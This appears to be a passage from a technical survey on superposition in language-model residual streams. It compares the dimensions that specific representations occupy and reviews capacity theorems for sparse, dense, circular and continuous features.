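Even after such corrections, variance doesn't show how many dimensions a model uses. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, compressed the final activations of six models into fewer dimensions and had each model predict the next token from the result. The last column below gives the width needed to keep perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within 5% of its original value. The participation ratio counts the directions that hold the variance, and it equals $n$ if $n$ directions share it equally.

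| Model | Width | Participation ratio | Directions that hold 90% of the variance | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 | 83% |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 | 71% |

In GPT-2 small, the top two directions hold 90% of the variance at the final layer, but removing the variation along them did no noticeable harm. Moving the activation along the eight directions of greatest variance changed the output by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for moves of the same length in random directions. Moving it along eight directions that Quemy chose for their effect on the output produced a change of 6.0 nats.

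*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) supports the same conclusion in Mistral. The 128 directions of greatest variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions in the middle of the model that best predicted its later activations. If overlap means the average squared projection of one set onto the other, random sets would overlap by about 3%, so these two are almost unrelated.

The widths Quemy reports are upper limits, because a better compression method might need fewer dimensions. They also come from one set of Wikipedia texts. But the variation between tokens fits superposition. About a third of tokens needed only eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128, and rare tokens tended to need more. Many rare features with directions spread over the whole space would produce this pattern, because a small subspace would leave most of them out.

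### Dimensions reported for each case

Most of the representations in the earlier sections take up far less than a tenth of the residual stream's width. The next table lists the available counts. The shares for weekdays and numbers are fractions of Llama 3.1 8B's width of 4,096.

| Representation and model | Where it is active | Dimensions | Share of width | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
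| Token position, GPT-2 | every token | 11–12 | 1.5% | Average over layers of rank estimates by Song and Zhong |
| Dense latents, last layer of Gemma 2 2B | at least one token in ten | about 50 | 2% | About 105 latents, if all are in opposite pairs |
| Language or topic | whole documents | not reported | unknown | none |
| Belief about a three-state process, small transformer | every token | 2 of 64 | 3% | Linear map to the correct beliefs |
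| Days of the week, Llama 3.1 8B | tokens that name a day | 2, or up to 7 | 0.05–0.17% | The circle alone, or seven separate directions |
| Numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B | tokens that name a number | 8–9 | 0.2% | Fitted line and circles |
| Character count, Claude 3.5 Haiku | most tokens of text with fixed-width lines | 6 | unknown | 95% of the variance in the averages |
| Character count, Llama 3.1 8B | same | 3 | 0.07% | 97% of the variance in the averages |

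If one model represented position, weekdays, numbers and a character count at the largest sizes in the table, these representations would take up 34 dimensions. Adding the dense latents would bring the total to 84, which is less than 4% of Gemma's width even though it counts position twice. Only the dense representations would need reserved dimensions.

The counts aren't fully comparable, because a rank estimate, a variance cut-off and the number of terms in a fitted curve can give different answers for the same representation. Several counts also describe averages over many texts, and variation around those averages could occupy more dimensions.

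The most important missing figure is the variance of the dense features relative to that of an active sparse feature, because it determines whether reserving dimensions for them is worthwhile. Sun and colleagues measured how often the dense latents are active and how their directions relate, but not the variance along each direction. The latents they could not explain may also combine several sparse features, in which case $r$ is not a count of dense features.

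No one knows how many context features are active at once in a real document, or how many dimensions they occupy together. The belief experiments give exact dimensions only for artificial processes. Anthropic doesn't publish the width of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we can't calculate what share of the residual stream its six-dimensional count takes up. None of these studies measured all the representations in the same layer of one model, so it is also unclear how much their subspaces overlap.

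## Which capacity theorems still apply

A capacity theorem relates the width $d$ of a layer to the number of features $m$ it can store or compute with when $k$ of them are active. Shi and colleagues point out that such results depend on the type of decoder, the values features can take and the permitted error, and that theorems that seem to conflict often differ in one of these choices. Most capacity theorems assume sparse, one-dimensional features, so always-on, multidimensional and continuous features each need a separate check.

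### Storing sparse features

The oldest results come from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long, sparse vector from a few measurements. Here, the measurements are the activation $x = Az$, where $z$ lists the values of the $m$ features and the columns of $A$ are the feature directions. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed that if $x$ has width of order $k \log(m/k)$, it is possible to exactly recover every real vector $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The decoder finds the vector $z'$ with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies $Az' = x$, which a later layer cannot do in one step.

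Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) replace this search with linear readouts in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and every readout must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every combination of at most $k$ active features. They prove that a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is sufficient and a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary.

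The required width $d$ grows as $k^2$ in the worst case, when all $k$ active features interfere with the same sign. Among $m$ random directions, the largest inner products are about $\sqrt{\log m / d}$, so the error in this case is about $k\sqrt{\log m / d}$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes a width proportional to $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$.

The lower bound uses Noga Alon's result that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large enough subset of features and find one readout that overlaps noticeably with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign, so the readout fails when those $k$ features are active together.

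Nearly the same lower bound holds for Boolean features, even if a readout only has to classify each one as on or off. Restricting features to 0 and 1 therefore saves little width, and adding a constant and a ReLU to the readout doesn't save much either.

Errors rarely all have the same sign. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) fixes the set of active features and draws the directions at random. The errors then partly cancel and grow like $\sqrt{k}$, so a width of order $k \log m$ is enough with high probability. The result also allows any real values between −1 and 1.

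The two guarantees differ widely at the size of Gemma 2 2B. Suppose its 2,304 dimensions store 36,864 sparse features and a readout may be off by up to one half. With the constants in the proof by Garg and colleagues, this width is enough for three active features. Vompa's bound allows 18, with a 1% chance that any readout fails.

Public SAEs suggest that about 100 features are active in Gemma on a typical token. With that many active, a normal approximation predicts errors greater than one half in about 600 of the 36,864 readouts. Gemma may work despite these errors, remove them with nonlinear steps, or store fewer features.

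Learned directions may also be worse than random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 released decoder matrices, 24 of them from SAEs. All had more cross-talk than random matrices of the same shape. Each one had some feature for which every linear readout failed at 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random matrix. The paper also notes that linear readouts can never reconstruct all real values exactly when $m$ exceeds $d$, but they can detect exactly which Boolean features are on.

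### Computing with Boolean features

Later layers also have to combine features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that takes $m$ Boolean features and computes the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are on. In the paper's construction, each neuron sums a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features in a pair gives that pair's AND, because a third active feature rarely falls in the same subset.

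If the input features are themselves in superposition, one such layer needs a width of about $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a deep network, errors would grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push every value back towards 0 or 1. The required width then rises to about $m^{2/3}$ times the square of the number of active features.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound on layer width by counting, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a layer only has to put $m$ features into a new order. There are $m!$ possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold about $\log_2 m!$ bits. A layer of width $n$ has $n^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, $n$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m \log m}$. At one bit per weight, a layer of width 2,304 could reorder at most about 315,000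 features.

The same bound holds for computing $m$ pairwise ANDs. A layer of width $n$ can therefore store exponentially many features but compute only about $n^2/\log n$ new ones. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches this limit when few features are active. The network size it requires roughly doubles with each additional active feature.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for threshold units to read every pairwise AND directly from it. For random directions and random Boolean inputs with $k$ of $m$ features active, the required width is between 2 and 16 times $k \log m$ when $k$ is very small compared with $m$. The multiple depends on how the threshold is set and on whether rare inputs with many errors count heavily. For 100 active features out of 36,864, the paper's formulas give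 widths of about 18,700 to 24,200.

| Result | Width | Values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse recovery by search | order $k \log(m/k)$ | any real values |
| Linear readout on every input, Garg and colleagues | order $k^2 \log m$ | real values from −1 to 1; the lower bound also covers Boolean values |
| Linear readout on a typical input, Vompa | order $k \log m$ | real values from −1 to 1 |
| All pairwise ANDs in one layer, Hänni and colleagues | about $\sqrt{m}$ | Boolean |
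| Deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues | about $m^{2/3}$ | Boolean |
| Lower bound for $m$ outputs, Adler and Shavit | order $\sqrt{m \log m}$ | any finite set of values |
| All pairwise ANDs from one stored vector, Li and colleagues | order $k \log m$ | Boolean |

### Adding always-on features

Suppose a layer also holds $r$ always-on features with values between −1 and 1. The storage theorems still apply if we count these features as active, which raises $k$ to $k + r$. This is wasteful because the guarantee then covers every set of $k + r$ active features, although $r$ of them are always the same. We could instead give the always-on features $r$ dimensions of their own. The next table compares the two options for $k = 100$, $r = 50$ and $m = 36{,}864$.

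| Result | Counted as active sparse features | Given their own dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout on every input | width × 2.25 | width + 50 |
| Linear readout on a typical input | width × 1.5 | width + 50 |
| Sparse recovery by search | width × 1.4 | width + 50 |

The $r$ dimensions are also necessary if the features can take every combination of values. Let $M$ be the $r \times r$ matrix of inner products between the readout vectors and directions of the always-on features. If $M$ were not invertible, there would be a list of values $g$, with largest absolute value 1, for which $Mg = 0$. The readouts would be the same for $g$ and $-g$, so the error for one of them would be at least 1, which is no better than always guessing 0. Any readout with an error below 1 therefore has an invertible $M$, and since the rank of $M$ is at most $d$, $d$ must be at least $r$. When $d$ is below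 $r$, a nonlinear decoder also has an error of at least 1, because some pair $g$ and $-g$ produces the same activation.

For linear readouts, the total width is exact too. Let $D$ be the smallest width that recovers the sparse features alone to within $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. Reserving dimensions shows that $D + r$ is enough for both kinds of feature. No narrower layer works:

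1. Take any layer that works for both kinds, and any sparse input $z$. Because $M$ is invertible, exactly one list of always-on values makes all $r$ of their readouts zero. The error limit keeps those values between −1 and 1, so this input is allowed.
2. On such inputs, the sparse readouts depend linearly on $z$ alone, and they must still be within $\varepsilon$ of $z$.
3. Fixing $r$ readouts at zero lowers the rank by $r$, so a layer of width $d - r$ could produce the same sparse readouts. Therefore $d - r$ is at least $D$.

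Under this guarantee, each always-on feature with a linear readout therefore requires exactly one dimension. A weak always-on feature can still share a dimension when only the average error matters, as in the previous section's estimate. The result also assumes that the features vary freely, but GPT-2's positional vectors only trace a curve through about eleven dimensions, so eleven is an upper limit on the number they require.

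Boolean features need at least one dimension each if all their combinations occur and a later layer reads each feature with a linear threshold. In two dimensions, each threshold is a line, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, which is too few for the eight combinations of three features. In general, $r$ thresholds in fewer than $r$ dimensions can't separate all $2^r$ combinations.

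The theorems on computation apply less well to dense features. In Adler and Shavit's construction, each additional always-on feature roughly doubles the resources required. Inputs that affect many outputs also need special treatment, and token position could affect every prediction.

Small trained networks also do worse when many inputs are active at once. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs. With three inputs active, the networks learned a working circuit. With about ten or more active, they began to learn cruder solutions, such as approximating each AND as 0.4 times the sum of its two inputs.

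Document-level context is less of a problem. A guarantee that covers every combination of active features holds on each token, regardless of which features were active on earlier tokens. But Vompa's guarantee allows a small share of combinations to fail, and if the context features stay the same throughout a document, those failures may be concentrated in a few documents.

### Features with several dimensions

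Suppose each of the $m$ features is a point on a circle of radius 1, with at most $k$ circles active. Treating the two coordinates as unrelated scalars doubles the number of active values, so the sufficient width, which is of order $k^2 \log m$, grows about fourfold.

This overstates the interference, because a point on a circle can't have both coordinates at their maximum at once. If a readout overlaps with each axis of the circle by at most $\mu$, the circle adds at most $\sqrt{2}\,\mu$ to the error rather than $2\mu$. The width then grows about twofold.

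A more careful count removes most of the remaining increase. The maximum interference from a circle is the length of the readout vector's projection onto the circle's plane. For random directions, this length exceeds $t/\sqrt{d}$ with probability $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is no greater than the standard bound for a single direction. The table gives the increase in width over one-dimensional features for 36,864 features of length 1.

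| Dimensions per feature | Coordinates as free scalars | Fixed length, overlap limited on each axis | Fixed length, random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 1.4 |

Garg and colleagues' theorem extends to Engels and colleagues' revised hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of many sparse features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A layer can therefore store almost as many sparse circular features as sparse one-dimensional ones.

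Three other bodies of theory deal with such features, but they count different things. In block-sparse compressed sensing, the unknown vector consists of $m$ blocks of $b$ coordinates each, and at most $k$ blocks are active. A width of order $k \log(m/k) + kb$ is sufficient. The first term is the width needed to identify the active blocks, and the second is the width needed to recover their coordinates. With $k = 100$ and $b = 2$, the total is about 790 before constant factors, compared with about 1,180 for the same coordinates without blocks. This theory counts subspaces, and its decoder again has to perform a search.

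Baraniuk and Wakin (2009), in *Random Projections of Smooth Manifolds*, show that a random projection nearly preserves all distances on a smooth manifold if the projection's width is proportional to the manifold's dimension times a logarithm that depends on the manifold's size and curvature. The manifold's dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, so the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one-dimensional, even though its curve bends through six dimensions. Preserving distances does not make the count linearly readable.

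*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2018) defines capacity as the number of manifolds per dimension that a flat boundary can divide into two arbitrary groups. Each manifold contains all the activations for one object. When each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2.

For very large circles, the boundary must run parallel to every circle's plane. With $P$ circles, this uses $2P$ dimensions and leaves $d - 2P$ to separate $P$ points, which is possible up to $P = 2(d - 2P)$, or 0.4 circles per dimension. At a width of 2,304, the limit therefore ranges from about 920 very large circles to about 4,600 very small ones. It grows only in proportion to $d$ because it covers arbitrary groupings of the circles. It also assumes that each input contains one manifold rather than a sum of several.

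### Continuous values and resolution

A real number can hold unlimited information, so a count of continuous features means little without a resolution. Suppose that each coordinate of the activation lies between $-R$ and $R$, and that a later layer can tell two activations apart only if some coordinate differs by at least $\delta$. Each coordinate then has at most $1 + 2R/\delta$ distinguishable values, so the layer can store at most

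$$d \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

This limit holds for any decoder and any kind of feature, whether sparse or dense, straight or curved. With $d = 2304$ and $\delta = R/10$, it is about 10,100 bits. The features considered above need much less:

| Information | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which 100 of 36,864 features are active | 992 |
| The values of those 100 features, at 21 levels each | 439 |
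| The values of 50 always-on features, at 21 levels each | 220 |
| A character count from 1 to 150, exact | 7.2 |
| A character count from 1 to 150, to within five characters | 3.9 |

Simple decoders reach only a small part of this limit. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) studies sums of random vectors representing symbols and finds a maximum of about 0.5 bits per dimension. For 2,304 dimensions, that is about 1,150 bits, barely more than are needed to specify the 100 active features. The comparison is rough because the study stores symbols from a list rather than features with graded values.

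Resolution also affects the linear-readout theorems, where the sufficient width grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed readout error. An on/off feature needs an error below one half. If a layer stored 150 character counts along one line from −1 to 1, telling them apart would require an error below about 0.0067, which raises the sufficient width to about 5,500 times that for an on/off feature.

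A count represented on a curve can tolerate more interference than one on a line. The six-dimensional code described in the section on character counts, which uses three frequencies, places neighbouring counts about seven times as far apart as the line does, so the interference can have about 45 times the variance. The extra dimensions raise the sufficient width by a factor of only 1.4. These calculations apply to a count that shares its space with other features. Haiku's count seems to share its subspace with few important features, so noise in computing the count may limit its resolution more than interference does.

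### The unit of counting

Because the theorems use different units, the same weekday representation enters them as one, two or seven features.

| Unit | Added to $m$ | Active on a token that names a day | Where the unit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible feature | 1 | 1 | Revised hypothesis, block-sparse recovery |
| Real coordinate | 2 | 2 | Linear readout of real values |
| Boolean value | 7 | 1 | Computation with ANDs |

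If each of a layer's 36,864 features had seven values on a circle, the layer would store 36,864 features, 73,728 coordinates (two per feature) or 258,048 Boolean values (seven per feature). All three totals are correct, but comparing two models makes sense only if both are counted in the same unit.

The choice has less effect on the width, which depends on the logarithm of $m$. Counting seven values instead of one feature raises $\log m$ by only 19%. The arrangement of the values matters more. If each day has its own direction, a threshold that detects Tuesday can tolerate an error of one half. On a flat circle of radius 1, a readout in Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for its neighbours, so the tolerance falls to 0.19. Keeping the same failure rate then takes about seven times the width. Placing the days on a flat circle can save dimensions, but it requires much less interference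 from other features.

### Rotations and running counts

The constructions that compute with Boolean features rely on the gap between 0 and 1. The sum of two Boolean features is 0, 1 or 2, so a threshold at 1.5 detects their AND. With graded values, the sum can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and a sum of 1.5 could come from two values of 0.75 or from 1 and 0.5. In Li and colleagues' formulas, the width increases with the inverse square of the smallest gap between a score and the threshold, so it grows without bound as this gap shrinks to zero.

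Error correction fails for the same reason. If interference changes a Boolean feature from 1 to 0.8, a layer can restore it to 1. But if interference changes an angle from 78° to 80°, a layer can't tell that the value is wrong, because 80° is also a valid angle. When the angle is represented as a point on a circle, a layer can correct the point's distance from the centre, but not a shift along the circle.

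With 100 active features in 2,304 dimensions, interference typically shifts the angle of a point on a circle of radius 1 by about 12°. If five successive steps each read and rewrite the angle with independent errors of this size, the total error is typically about 27°, slightly more than half the angle between adjacent weekdays. If the circle represents only seven separate days, a layer could still correct the error after each step by moving the activation back towards the nearest day. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around activations in GPT-2 small, which Hänni and colleagues, who include Mendel, regard as weak evidence of error correction. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues measured low sensitivity around each weekday.

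The lower bound by Adler and Shavit still applies because it requires only a finite set of inputs and outputs, which rounding provides. Suppose a layer must rotate each of $m$ circles by its own fixed angle, chosen from $q$ possibilities. There are $q^m$ such tasks, so the weights must hold at least $m \log_2 q$ bits. With 100 possible angles, this is about 6.6 bits per circle.

A fixed rotation needs no neurons, because a matrix can perform it. Adding two numbers on a circle, however, means rotating by an angle that varies with the input, which requires products such as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$. ReLU neurons can approximate a product through

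$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4} ,$$

with each square replaced by a chain of straight segments. For $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, an error of at most 0.01 takes about 20 neurons, and an error ten times smaller takes about three times as many. Gated neurons such as those in Llama multiply two readings, so they need far fewer.

A capacity theorem for rotations would therefore have to state the periods of the circles, the resolution, the type of neuron, and how many circles are active and need combining at once. It would also have to state how errors grow from layer to layer, since errors along the circle can't be corrected.

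A theorem for running counts would need assumptions about a whole sequence, whereas the Boolean results treat each activation on its own. For the character count, the assumptions would include the range of token lengths, the longest line, the event that resets the count, the accuracy needed at each point and the number of attention heads, since the heads add up the token lengths. Haiku's heads compute each sum afresh from the tokens of the current line, so an error in one count does not pass directly to the next, and errors need not grow with each token.

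### Subtracting, regrouping or replacing

The simplest response to these gaps is to subtract the dense part and apply the existing theorems to the remaining $d - r$ dimensions. The proof above shows that this is exact for linear readouts, but in practice researchers have to know which directions are dense. If some of Gemma's unexplained dense latents are mixtures of sparse features, subtracting them would remove part of what the theorem is supposed to count.

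Counting subspaces instead of directions accounts for sparse circles and helices with almost no extra width, and it combines easily with subtraction. Bhalla and colleagues also give conditions under which a dictionary can recover such features. But researchers still have to decide which coordinates belong together, and the weekday example shows that they may not have enough evidence to do so.

The cases so far don't require replacing the theory, because they don't show that its account of storage fails. The storage theorems still hold when a few dimensions are reserved and features have several dimensions. They don't answer Mendel's question of why the days are in order, because reordering the points on a circle leaves the capacity unchanged. A theory of arrangement could therefore supplement them without contradicting them.

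The case for a new theory is stronger for computation. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that continuous features and discrete features with more than two values may be common in real networks, and they leave open whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse. Existing constructions may also describe trained networks poorly even when their assumptions hold. Newgas trained networks on sparse Boolean inputs, and they learned a dense circuit in which every neuron contributed to every output, rather than the construction by Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron reads only a few inputs.
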